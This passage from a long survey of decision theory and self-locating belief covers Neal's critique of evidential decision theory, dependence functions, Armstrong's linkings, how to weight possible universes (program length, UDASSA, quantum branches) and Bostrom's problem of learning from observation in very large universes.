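Neal limits this argument to simulations that have experiences. A predictor could instead sort people into categories by ordinary observation and learn how often the members of each category take one box. You would then know that you were the real participant, and Neal thinks you should take both boxes. For example, someone in a town of Norwegians and Italians might make predictions with 80% accuracy, perhaps from church membership lists or bowling scores. As you reached for both boxes, you would expect the closed one to be empty. But if you knew exactly which influences connected your choice to the prediction, you would take both boxes whatever those influences were, so Neal concludes that you should also take both without knowing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has rejected a similar argument because he thinks learning the cause changes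 the problem, since your choice is then no longer evidence about what is in the box.

In a simpler version, the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills every closed box if most people in the population would take one box, and none if most would take two. You know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you consider these equally likely. If you think you are typical, taking one box raises your credence that most people do so to

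(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and EDT recommends it. Yet the closed boxes are either all full or all empty, and in both cases the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Everyone would be better off if the whole population took one box, but one member does not choose for the others unless their decisions depend on the same algorithm.

Neal sees the prisoner's dilemma the same way. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, can each let the other receive $1,000,000 or divert $1,000 to herself instead. Under EDT, Alice should cooperate if Sue's probability of cooperating is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given that Alice cooperates than given that she defects. But if people from one population are paired at random, those who cooperate get $1,000 less on average than those who defect.

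Another of Neal's examples makes EDT look stranger. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservative. The voter's decision is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about whether anyone else will. Voting would therefore be evidence of a worse result for the liberal candidate, so EDT recommends staying at home.

UDT can disagree with EDT in these cases. A shared upbringing can make two people's choices correlate even if changing the output of one person's algorithm would not have changed the other's choice. But UDT also does not require a simulation to have experiences to count as an instance of the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest a reason to ignore this requirement, which is that if an agent believes something will act exactly as the agent does, perhaps it should treat that thing as an exact copy, whatever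 goes on inside it.

### How strongly something depends on the agent

Cooper and colleagues ask how the behaviour of each part of the environment varies with the agent's policy, rather than dividing the world into instances of the agent and everything else. They call the parts whose behaviour varies dependants. If the agent chooses the policy π, dependant j follows the policy Fj(π), where Fj is its dependence function. At each decision point that belongs to dependant j, the act is drawn at random from Fj(π). For an exact copy of the agent, Fj(π) is π. The dependence functions describe what the agent believes about these connections, without specifying the mechanism behind them.

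The question is then whether some set of self-locating beliefs would give a causal agent no reason to depart from the ex ante optimal policy. In the main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only Theodora defects, and 2 if both defect. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug making her forget the first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

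The twins think alike, but Theodora is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she believes that Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This rises from 1/6 when p is 0 to 5/6 when p is 1. Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Two wakings would produce six simulated Dorotheas alongside the real one, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 1/7 in being the real one.

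If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating at that waking by 2/3. This gains Dorothea 3 if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking. Overall, cooperating is better than defecting by

6/7 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 − 1/7 × 2.

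| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | Does a causal Dorothea keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy, 0.88, and the worst, 0.36, both pass the causal test. As with exact copies, the beliefs are consistent with the best policy but don't rule out a worse one.

A finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function only if it is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. The function 4p(1 − p), for example, does not qualify. At p = 0 the dependant never cooperates, so it must defect whenever all its simulations defect. But at p = 1/2 it must always cooperate, even though all its simulations might defect.

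If a function is merely continuous, the agent can approximate it with more and more simulations. The best policies for these approximate problems converge on the best policies for the original. If the function is also differentiable, a method called generalised generalised thirding avoids simulations altogether. It works because a causal agent only needs to know the effect of a small change in its policy:

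1. Suppose that the agent shifts its policy slightly towards some act. The policy of dependant j then shifts towards some response, at ρj times the rate.
2. The agent's credence in being at a decision point of dependant j is proportional to ρj times the expected number of visits to that point.
3. The agent assumes that if it is there, its act will produce the corresponding response.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, under these beliefs, the slope condition for exact copies still determines which policies pass the causal test, so every optimal policy passes.

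They apply the method to a second version of the twins' problem, in which a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2. If she plans to cooperate with probability p, she really cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that Theodora has the same overall probability of cooperating on both occasions, which means √(0.8p + 0.1) at each waking. This is not a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce it. The best policy is always to cooperate. A suitable choice of weights is 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6. Cooperating costs her 2 if she is herself. If she is Theodora at one of the wakings, it raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2. Cooperating is therefore better by

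5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

The problem does not determine these weights. At the optimal policy, the agent could also use a weight of 1 for each twin, which would make Dorothea's credence in being herself 1/3 instead of 1/6. In the first version, Theodora could run a fourth simulation at each waking and ignore it, which would lower the credence from 1/7 to 1/9. Neither change affects which policies pass. The beliefs do justify the best policy, but because they can vary so freely, they look more like a record of how strongly other things depend on Dorothea's policy than like opinions about where she is.

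The method also takes the dependence functions as given. Cooper and colleagues calculate the ex ante payoff by conditioning on the policy, as EDT would, so even a prediction based on the agent's genes can count as a dependant. Someone who agrees with Neal about predictions based on categories would exclude such correlations, and the theorems cannot show which view is right.

### Cases where no beliefs work

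Continuity is essential. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and abstaining is worth 0. A policy of drinking with positive probability p is worth −100p, so the best policy is never to drink.

An agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it gains 1 by drinking. If it is part of the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink anyway. A causal agent therefore prefers to drink if it gives any credence to being the real agent.

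Cooper and colleagues use this case to prove that no belief rule with two modest properties can always support the best policy:

- If an exact copy of the agent has a positive probability of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that copy, and believes that choosing an act there makes the copy more likely to take it.
- The agent gives no credence to situations that have no chance of occurring, such as facing poisoned wine under a policy of never drinking.

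A causal agent could refuse the wine only by denying that it might be itself, or by believing that it might be somewhere it cannot be. If we dropped the requirements that rule out such beliefs, a rule that still approved the best policy in every problem would sometimes have to approve every randomising policy, including bad ones. A UDT agent just compares 0 with −100p and abstains.

The positive results also require the instances to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the real and simulated agents toss separate coins to choose a box, the real agent gains 50 cents on average. If their coins always land the same way, the real agent always finds an empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent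 that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of containing $3, so it would rather pay for one.

### Links that agents adopt

Armstrong uses "linkings" to include unlike agents without requiring any of them to wonder which one they are. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will decide alike". It is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe that they will decide alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will decide differently is not self-confirming, because it leads both players to defect.

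An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the original weights. Armstrong compares this to a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate. A causal decision theorist would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor would want all the agents to have it. Real agents would have to commit themselves instead. Following the same theory is not enough to link two agents, because an altruistic philosopher and a selfish one would bet differently even if both believed they would bet alike.

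Armstrong's example uses Beauty's coupon, which pays £1 on tails. If she wants the money for an impersonal cause, identical instances will pay up to £2/3. Now suppose each instance independently has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at an extra 5 pence, perhaps because she likes the colour. The instances can still correctly believe that they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or above about £0.72, but not if it is in between. If they believed it at £0.68, for instance, an instance who likes the colour would buy and one who doesn't would refuse, so the belief would be false. Without this belief linking their decisions, each considers only her own purchase, and neither buys.

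The two kinds of instance prefer different linkings, and Armstrong leaves open whether they should choose one before or after learning how much they like the coupon. Choosing beforehand would help, since a Beauty who counted the extra 5 pence for every instance could decide on Sunday that those who like the colour will pay up to about £0.72 and the others up to £2/3. Agents who have never shared a past or a goal cannot settle the matter this way.

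Suppose two such agents get 1 each if they act independently. They could coordinate on a plan worth 6 to the first and 2 to the second, or on another with those values reversed. Both prefer either plan to acting independently, but they disagree about which is better, and if each follows its own favourite they may coordinate on neither. Armstrong accepts that the decision then becomes a negotiation, and that the theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, method of dividing the gains. The theory assumes such a method exists but does not supply one. It also has no rule for a linking that is likely but not certain to hold, which is usually the most that people who merely reason alike can expect.

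## Choosing weights for the possible universes

The initial choice of weights matters a great deal for a UDT agent because it never revises them. Two Bayesians who start with different priors usually agree once they have shared enough evidence. Two UDT agents with different weights will often come to act alike too, but they may not if their policies still affect what happens in universes that the evidence excludes.

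In counterfactual mugging, an agent should pay Omega only if No-mega, who rewards refusal, has less than about 33% of the weight. If one agent gives No-mega 3% of the weight and another gives it 97%, the first pays Omega and the second refuses, and nothing they observe will bring them to agree. They would need to know what the weights measure before they could argue about whose are better.

### What the weights could measure

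In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai describes four readings that he had held or considered, and finds a difficulty in each.

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. It seems arbitrary that this world should be the real one, and very lucky that it contains life, since most possible worlds do not. We also know nothing about the process that selected it, so we have no basis for choosing the weights.
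- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. Before observing anything, the agent has no reason to favour one world over another, but it cannot give them all equal weight.
- Some possible worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. (Some people call this quantity "measure" or "reality fluid".) It seems arbitrary which worlds have more of it, and again we know nothing about the process that distributes it.
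- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. This choice seems arbitrary too, but perhaps an agent is allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai adds that this reading may just add another hard problem to the existing pile of problems about values.

Equal weights fail because there may be infinitely many worlds. The total would be infinite if each world had the same positive weight, and zero if each had zero weight. Some commenters suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range instead, as for a point chosen at random on a line. Others replied that what counts as "evenly" depends on how we label the worlds. If we label them with numbers x between 0 and 1 and spread the weight evenly, half of it lies below x = 1/2. If we relabel each world with y = x², the same half lies below y = 1/4, so the weight is no longer even.

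Dai thinks the weights are arbitrary on all four readings. The initial weights should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. One might answer that evolution has built useful information into our genes, but Dai replies that we can trust such a prior only if evolution approximates Bayesian updating, and then we have to ask what prior evolution started from.

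Dai leans towards the fourth reading because arbitrary weights are less of a problem under it than under the others. It also suits UDT, which uses weights only to multiply utilities. Doubling a universe's weight has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling all the utilities within it, so UDT doesn't require the weight to be a belief.

If the weights are degrees of caring, ordinary beliefs still need an explanation. One commenter imagined an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads. The altruist is surely almost certain that it landed tails here, so that certainty cannot be a degree of caring. The commenter suggested that a probability might also reflect how much one can influence a world. On this view, the altruist's certainty reflects which worlds a choice made after seeing tails can affect, and the original weights do not change.

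### Every mathematical structure

The weights also depend on which universes are in the ensemble. The widest candidate is the Level IV multiverse of the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. On this view, if a complete physics would describe our universe as a mathematical structure, then universes with any other consistent laws are equally real, including ones that nobody could live in.

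In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai made Level IV the default ensemble for a general decision theory, for two reasons. We cannot rule out that Tegmark is right, and if he is, an agent with a smaller ensemble might choose badly because it left out most of what exists. We might also care about mathematical structures themselves, whether or not they exist physically. An agent with the Level IV ensemble would try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about.

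This makes the procedure's unsolved problems as hard as they can be. The agent must deal with logical uncertainty in every branch of mathematics, and someone must translate human preferences into preferences over arbitrary structures. The definition of the ensemble is also unclear. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* replaces it with the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, on the grounds that such a sequence can encode any imaginable reality. The paper weights the sequences with a measure based on computer programs.

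### Weighting by program length

The usual way to weight possible universes is to favour those that a short program can generate. A universe's weight is the probability that a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, generates it when fed random bits. This is the universal distribution, which grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin.

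The chance that random bits match a given program halves with each additional bit in the program. Suppose universe A has the program 0, universe B has 10 and universe C has 110. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the remaining 1/8 belongs to programs that begin with 111. An act that gains $1 in A and loses $1 in each of B and C, with no effect elsewhere, has a weighted value of 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = $0.125. If the three universes counted equally, it would lose an average of $0.33. With programs of realistic length, a small difference in length has a large effect on weight. A universe whose program is 110 bits long gets less than a thousandth of the weight of one whose program is 100 bits long.

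No program in this example is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Matolcsi (2026) points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that without such a restriction, giving each n-bit program a weight of 1/2ⁿ makes the total infinite. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the programs of each length have a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. The weights then have to fall faster, for instance if each one is also divided by n².

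Program length captures part of what people mean by simplicity. A law under which the sun keeps rising needs a shorter program than one with an exception for 1 June. But the length depends on the machine. Matolcsi imagines a machine whose programming language has Bigfoot built in, so that "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. Defenders of weighting by program length answer that the choice of machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor. If a 20-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs, then any program needs at most 20 extra bits on the first machine, which lowers its weight by a factor of at most about a million.

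A constant factor stops mattering to a Bayesian with unlimited evidence, but Matolcsi objects that nobody has unlimited evidence when deciding whether to open the door. Even unlimited evidence would not help a UDT agent with No-mega. If No-mega's program is five bits longer than Omega's on one machine, No-mega has 1/33 of their combined weight and the agent should pay. On a machine where it is five bits shorter, No-mega has 32/33 and the agent should refuse.

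An ensemble in which every universe is the output of a program also excludes some possible universes, such as those with a halting oracle. A halting oracle is a device that correctly answers whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can do. Dai once asked what we should think if trustworthy aliens told us they had one. This ensemble gives their claim zero weight, and Matolcsi sees no reason to be so certain that it is false.

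### Pointing to an observer

These weights apply to whole universes, and a universe may contain many observers. One can instead apply the universal distribution to an observer's experience at a given moment, written as a string of bits. Hal Finney, a cryptographer and participant in Dai's mailing list, set out this view in *UD + ASSA* (2005). The view, usually called UDASSA, combines the universal distribution (UD) with the "absolute self-selection assumption" (ASSA), under which you treat your present moment of experience as drawn at random from all such moments, according to their weights. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* credits ideas from Dai, Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

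Supporters generally assume that the shortest program for an experience has two parts. The first generates a universe, and the second finds the observer within it and prints the observer's experience. If the parts take L and m bits, the experience gets a weight of about 1/2^(L+m) from that location. Matolcsi suggests that the second part could find a person on Earth by starting from the coldest spot in the universe's history, which is probably in a human laboratory, and specifying a time and a distance from it.

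UDASSA therefore counts copies differently from SIA, which counts each one equally. Suppose Sleeping Beauty's heads and tails universes have programs of equal length, and the Monday waking takes the same number of bits to locate in both. The table shows her credences if the Tuesday waking takes extra bits to locate, perhaps because the program finds the first waking and then moves to the next.

| Extra bits to locate Tuesday | Monday-heads | Monday-tails | Tuesday-tails |
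|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.4998 | 0.4998 | 0.0005 |

With no extra bits, Sleeping Beauty is a thirder. With ten, she gives heads a probability of almost exactly 1/2, as a halfer does, but she is also nearly certain that it is Monday, which a halfer is not.

The size of the universe matters too. Suppose a program locates observers by their coordinates. In the Presumptuous Philosopher, if T2's universe has a trillion times as many observers because it is a trillion times larger, an observer's coordinates take about 40 more bits. Each observer's weight falls by a factor of about a trillion, so the two theories get roughly equal weight. Ken Olum wanted this result when he proposed that a theory's probability might fall with the size of its universe. But if the universes are the same size and T4's is a trillion times more densely populated,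 the coordinates are equally long under both theories, and T4 gets a trillion times the weight, as under SIA.

UDASSA has an advantage in an infinite universe, where infinitely many copies cannot all have the same positive weight without making the total infinite. Under UDASSA, most copies take so many bits to locate that the total stays finite. However, two people with exactly the same experiences can have very different weights because one is easier to locate. This is an odd way to decide where to expect to be, and a worse way to decide whom to care for, since someone's pain would count half as much if her location took one more bit to specify.

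UDASSA's implications are also very hard to work out, because nobody knows which programs are shortest, and the answer varies with the machine. A commenter on Matolcsi's post saw no strong reason to think that the best program consists of a universe and a pointer, since there must be many clever alternatives. For example, if someone saved all of their visual experience to a hard drive, a program that located the drive might be simpler than one that located the person. Calculations like those above cannot be done without the two-part structure.

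People could also try to increase their own weight. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi describes civilisations racing to build the largest obelisk, because "near the biggest obelisk" is a short description of a location. They might also cover the galaxy with the written program of a universe they like, so that a short program could find and run it. If weights measure how real things are, both schemes would make something more real by making it easier to describe.

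UDT puts weights only on whole universes, but an agent that accepts UDASSA can still use UDT by making its utility function count each instance in proportion to how easy that instance is to locate. This would be an alternative to summing or averaging over the instances.

### Caring about quantum branches

Philosophers of physics had already considered caring weights for a different set of worlds. In the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Each branch has an amplitude, which is a complex number. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of an outcome as the squared size of its amplitude. If all the outcomes occur, it is unclear what this is a probability of.

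Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that people who believe the universe branches need not be uncertain about what will happen, because they know they will have a successor in every branch. They do need a rule for weighing their successors' interests, and Greaves proposes that they should care about each one in proportion to its branch's squared amplitude. Suppose the squared amplitudes are 0.2 for branch A and 0.8 for branch B, and a ticket that costs $x pays $1 in A. If the agent buys it, the successor in A gains $(1 − x) and the successor in B loses $x. These balance when 0.2(1 − x) = 0.8x, so the agent should pay up to $0.20, the same as someone who thought A had a 20% chance of happening.

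An account based on caring weights also has to explain why experiments support quantum mechanics, since a theory on which everything happens somewhere seems compatible with any result. Greaves adapts a standard argument for Bayesian updating. If agents bet according to their caring weights but revise their confidence in a theory by some nontrivial rule other than Bayesian updating, a bookmaker can offer them a series of bets that loses them money in every branch. Greaves admits that the argument does not work against someone who insists that the results are irrelevant to the theory and never revises their confidence in it.

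David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to prove that a rational agent must use squared amplitudes as weights. One of their axioms is that an agent should be indifferent between two bets on the same measurement, with the same payoffs, that differ only in how it is carried out. Greaves thinks this axiom loses its intuitive support if the agent isn't uncertain about anything. The Everettian must then accept the squared-amplitude rule more or less as a primitive, and the proof shows only that doing so is coherent.

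In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that no such principle can justify the Born rule. If a sceptic refuses to adopt a primitive rule, its defender has no further argument to offer. The rule also refers to amplitudes, which most possible worlds don't have, so it is unlikely to be a basic principle of reason. The defender also can't claim that people who follow the rule will probably do better. In some branches, people ignore it and always succeed, and the defender can't dismiss them as improbable before establishing what probability means. The same point weakens betting arguments like Greaves's. The loss they rely on is not certain, because in some branches the bookmaker never completes the bets.

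These objections target the claim that rationality requires particular weights. Dai's fourth reading does not include that claim, and it differs from Greaves's proposal in other ways. Greaves's agent weighs its own successors, whereas Dai's may care about universes that contain no instance of it. Greaves keeps ordinary degrees of belief in physical theories, while Dai applies caring weights to every possible world. Greaves can also take the weights from physics. A commenter on Dai's post thought this offered some hope for an objective weighting of all worlds, but had seen no attempt to weigh quantum worlds against non-quantum ones.

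### Caring only about pleasant worlds

Without numbers from physics, an agent seems free to choose any weights it likes. One of Dai's commenters concluded that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste. The commenter saw no reason to favour simple worlds, where terrible things can happen, over worlds where everything works out well, and called weights that favour the second kind a "wishful thinking" prior.

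Dai agreed that the initial weights are a matter for moral philosophy rather than rationality, as the utility function already is. But thinking something would still not make it true, because the right decision is determined by the weights a person actually has. Most people also care about worlds where things do not go well, and want their decisions to improve those worlds. Dai compared adopting the wishful prior to changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite utility.

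Dai also asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real and that you must base your decisions on how much you care about each. If you would carry on much as before, you already care more about simple worlds.

The commenter was not sure that caring explains this. The commenter remembered that wishing had failed in the past, and took these memories as evidence of continuing to live in a world with simple laws. This is a belief about which world one is in, as in Dai's second reading. The test cannot distinguish the two explanations, because neither a person who expects to be in a simple world nor one who cares most about simple worlds will buy the lottery tickets.

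The wishful prior is also less useful than it seems. An agent that cares only about worlds where everything goes well whatever it does has no reason to choose one act over another, because its choices make no difference to anything it values. To have a use for decision theory, it must care about some worlds where things could go badly. It could still favour strange worlds, such as one that rewards people for covering themselves in red paint, another of the commenter's examples. Dai replies only that hardly anyone favours such worlds, which does not show that favouring them would be a mistake.

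### Doing without probability

Matolcsi argues that probability is the wrong concept for questions about simulations, infinite universes and one's place among copies. One of the two definitions of probability Matolcsi considers uses a formal prior, which depends on the choice of machine and excludes uncomputable universes. This prior also gives heavy weight to the possibility that we are in a simulation, so that possibility might dominate even a forecast of rain.

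The other way defines a probability by the odds at which one would bet. Money is a poor unit for this, since ten dollars paid only if there is hyperinflation may be worth less than one dollar paid only if there is not, so Matolcsi tries chocolate instead. Whenever Sleeping Beauty wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if an independent random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two.

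If two forgotten pieces are twice as good as one, the first option is worth 1/2 and the second is worth 1/2 × p + 1/2 × 2p, so p = 1/3. If a second identical experience adds nothing, she cares only about getting at least one piece. The second option is then worth

1/2 × p + 1/2 × [1 − (1 − p)²] = (3p − p²)/2,

which equals 1/2 when p is about 0.382. Matolcsi thinks that the second piece adds something, but less than the first, which puts the probability somewhere in between.

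The cleanest prize Matolcsi can think of is a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. With this prize, Beauty's probability is 1/3 again, but the prize fails for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because we would have to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday questions, assuming that we are not in a simulation. For other questions, he asks which act leads to a better world by his own values.

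One commenter replied that problems with particular priors and prizes do not show that probability is at fault, and that winning hypothetical bets is different from how likely something is. The chocolate example partly supports this reply because p, like the price of Armstrong's coupons, depends on Beauty's values, which is a reason not to define beliefs by such bets. Someone who argues for 1/3 without bets, as Elga did, can accept everything Matolcsi says about chocolate.

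The last post in the series, *An attempted synthesis*, develops the caring reading into a scheme called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. The agent cares about several distributions over worlds and moments. Each has a fixed weight, and the value available from each is bounded, so no world can dominate the decision through an infinite reward. If one distribution has 2% of the weight, the agent can gain at most 2% of its total utility there, even if the universe turns out to have a hundred times as many stars as the agent thought.

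Matolcsi rejects Scott Garrabrant's proposal to care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity, and gives simplicity-based distributions only about 0.1% of the weight. He gives most of the rest to what he calls "mystical" distributions, such as one weighted towards the most dramatic worlds. He thinks simplicity appeals to us because we have already seen how well simple laws describe our world, so building it into the prior uses that evidence too early.

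Matolcsi's behaviour stays fairly normal because his choices can do little for the mystical worlds. Living in a simple-looking world would be a good way to influence the most dramatic one only if, say, a deity there had some reason to create simple-looking worlds. Matolcsi starts such stories at 0.1%, the same figure he gives the simple distributions, and divides by four because they are contrived. The mystical distributions therefore get about 0.025%, or a fifth of his total influence. He lowers this share to 1%, mainly because he has little idea what would help.

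The scheme also gives an intermediate answer to a version of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Theories A and B both imply a million real worlds, each with a different value of a physical constant. All of them can support life under A, but only one can under B. SIA makes B about a million times less probable than A. Matolcsi cares about inhabited worlds in general. He also cares about the average life under A and the average life under B, each a tenth as much. If all his influence is on inhabited worlds, B gets a weight of 1/12, or about 8.3%. If B had also predicted the value that physicists then measured, he would bet as if B were almost certain, whereas SIA would give B only 50%.

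These answers depend on giving each theory its own distribution, which Matolcsi would not do for the two sides of a coin. He gives the obelisk builders no weight because he says he does not care about such tricks. He acknowledges the danger of adjusting the weights until they produce the desired answer. He has also withdrawn his preliminary calculations about why humanity appears so early in the universe's history.

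## Learning from observation in very large or infinite universes

Matolcsi would bet heavily on a theory that had correctly predicted a measurement. But if the universe is large enough, it is hard to explain how any measurement could favour one theory over another. Bostrom sets out this problem and proposes a solution in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002).

### When every observation occurs

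Black holes emit radiation at random, so each has a tiny but positive probability of emitting a human brain in any given state, including the state of reading a particular number off an instrument. With enough black holes, some brain will almost certainly have each possible experience. Bostrom calls a universe a Big World if it is large and random enough that every possible human observation very probably occurs in it.

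Suppose theory T1 puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 kelvin, and T2 puts it at 3.1. Both theories imply a Big World. Astronomers measure 2.7. Let E be the statement that someone makes this measurement. By Bayes's theorem,

P(T1 | E)/P(T2 | E) = P(E | T1)/P(E | T2) × P(T1)/P(T2).

E has a probability of almost 1 under both theories, so the first ratio on the right is about 1 and the measurement changes nothing. The same reasoning applies to any other measurement, so astronomers could learn that they live in a Big World and then nothing more.

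Random processes also produce instruments and laboratories, so for any given number, an observer somewhere correctly reads a real instrument showing it. Assuming that most of our observations are accurate therefore does not help.

Bostrom considers the conclusion absurd and attributes it to how the evidence is stated. Astronomers know that *they* are making the measurement, not just that someone is. Under SSA, the probability of this stronger evidence is the fraction of observers in the reference class who make that measurement. If the fraction is 99% under T1 and one in a million under T2, the measurement favours T1 by 990,000 to 1. Some observers would still see 2.7 if T2 were true, but we would be unlikely to be among them.

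This works only if the reference class includes observers with experiences different from ours. If it contains only observers with exactly our experience, the fraction is 1 under both theories and the problem returns. Double halving uses this narrow class, so it has the same problem.

### Betting after seeing blue

If a UDT agent's policy is to rely on T1 after reading 2.7, the policy helps nearly all observers if T1 is true and harms only the few who read 2.7 if T2 is true. The agent still has to choose how to combine the observers' gains and losses.

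The method matters when theories imply different numbers of observers. Let theories A and B have equal weight. Under A, 90 of 100 observers see blue and the rest see red. Under B, 1,000 of 10,000 see blue. Everyone who sees blue can take a bet that wins g if A is true and loses l if B is true. If the agent sums gains over all observers, a policy of accepting is worth

1/2 × 90 × g − 1/2 × 1,000 × l,

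which is positive if l is less than 9/100 of g. The agent should risk at most 9 cents to win a dollar, so it bets on A at odds of 9 to 100. If it averages gains over all observers, the policy is worth

1/2 × 90/100 × g − 1/2 × 1,000/10,000 × l,

and the agent should risk up to $9 to win a dollar, which is odds of 9 to 1.

| How the agent combines gains | Odds on A before looking | After blue | After red |
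|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 to 100 | 9 to 100 | 1 to 900 |
| Average over all observers | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Average over those who see the same colour | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Seeing blue multiplies the odds on A by nine whether the agent sums or averages over everyone, because blue is nine times as common under A. The two kinds of agent differ only in their odds before the observation. If T1 and T2 imply the same number of observers, this difference disappears, and both agents learn from a measurement of the background radiation as any scientist would. An agent that averages only over those who share its observation learns nothing. The same is true of someone who is selfish in Armstrong's psychological sense and identifies only with people having exactly the same experience, although before looking, this person would have wanted to bet at 9 to 1 after seeing blue.

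An experiment can be informative and still be useless for a particular decision. If the bet offers even money, a summing agent bets on B whichever colour it sees, so seeing the colour has no value to it. The Presumptuous Philosopher skips the physicists' experiment for the same reason. An averaging agent would bet on A after seeing blue and on B after seeing red.

The averaging agent must still decide whom to include in its average. Suppose it also cares about people who never see either colour, and there are equally many of them under A and B. Including them moves its odds towards the summing agent's, as in Armstrong's coupon example. With 879 such people, its odds after seeing blue fall to about even, and with more it favours B.

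### An indifference principle for cosmology

*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) proposes a rule of belief that needs no such choice. An observer's subjective state is everything she believes about herself and her surroundings at a given instant. To work out what a theory predicts for her, the paper uses a long imaginary list of universes, in which each possible universe appears in proportion to its probability under the theory. Under the paper's Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, she should reason as if she had been picked at random from all the observers on the list who are in her subjective state.

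Suppose a theory allows two universes. The first has probability 1/3 and contains one observer in her state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has probability 2/3 and contains two such observers, one of whom will have a heart attack within a day. A list of 300 universes contains about 100 + 400 = 500 such observers, of whom 100 + 200 = 300 have heart attacks. Her probability of having one is therefore 60%. SSA would give 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%.

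This reference class is as narrow as the one that caused trouble for Bostrom, but Azhar and colleagues apply it before the experiment. Observers who share a subjective state beforehand can later see different results, so a theory can make the actual result improbable. An observer who sees the result then updates her confidence in the theory by Bayes's theorem.

Their argument for counting observers is a version of Elga's argument about Sleeping Beauty, as they acknowledge. Suppose a theory gives equal probability to a universe with a million observers in your state and a universe with only one, and that the observers in each universe are numbered. If you learned that your number was 1, exactly one observer in each universe would fit, so the two universes should seem equally likely. In the larger universe, you are equally likely to have any number from 1 to a million, so each of those possibilities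 is as probable as the single possibility in the smaller universe. The larger universe is therefore a million times more probable.

Halfers can resist this argument in the same way they resist Elga's. Adlam objects to another of Elga's arguments that learning such a fact can replace pure uncertainty about location with uncertainty about which world is actual, so ordinary conditioning need not relate the credences before and after.

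Azhar and colleagues deny that they are committed to SIA, because they count observers only when working out what a single theory predicts. They do not give a theory a higher prior for predicting more observers. In the blue-seer example, if A and B are rival theories with equal priors, seeing blue gives A odds of 9 to 1. If they are two equally probable outcomes of a single theory, A's odds are 9 to 100, because there are 90 blue-seers in A and 1,000 in B. So if physicists discovered that a random event in the early universe had settled whether A or B was true, their odds would change by a factor of a hundred, even though the two possibilities and their initial probabilities had not changed. They could remove the difference by giving B a prior a hundred times larger, but that is the adjustment SIA recommends.

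### Maximising the number of correct observers

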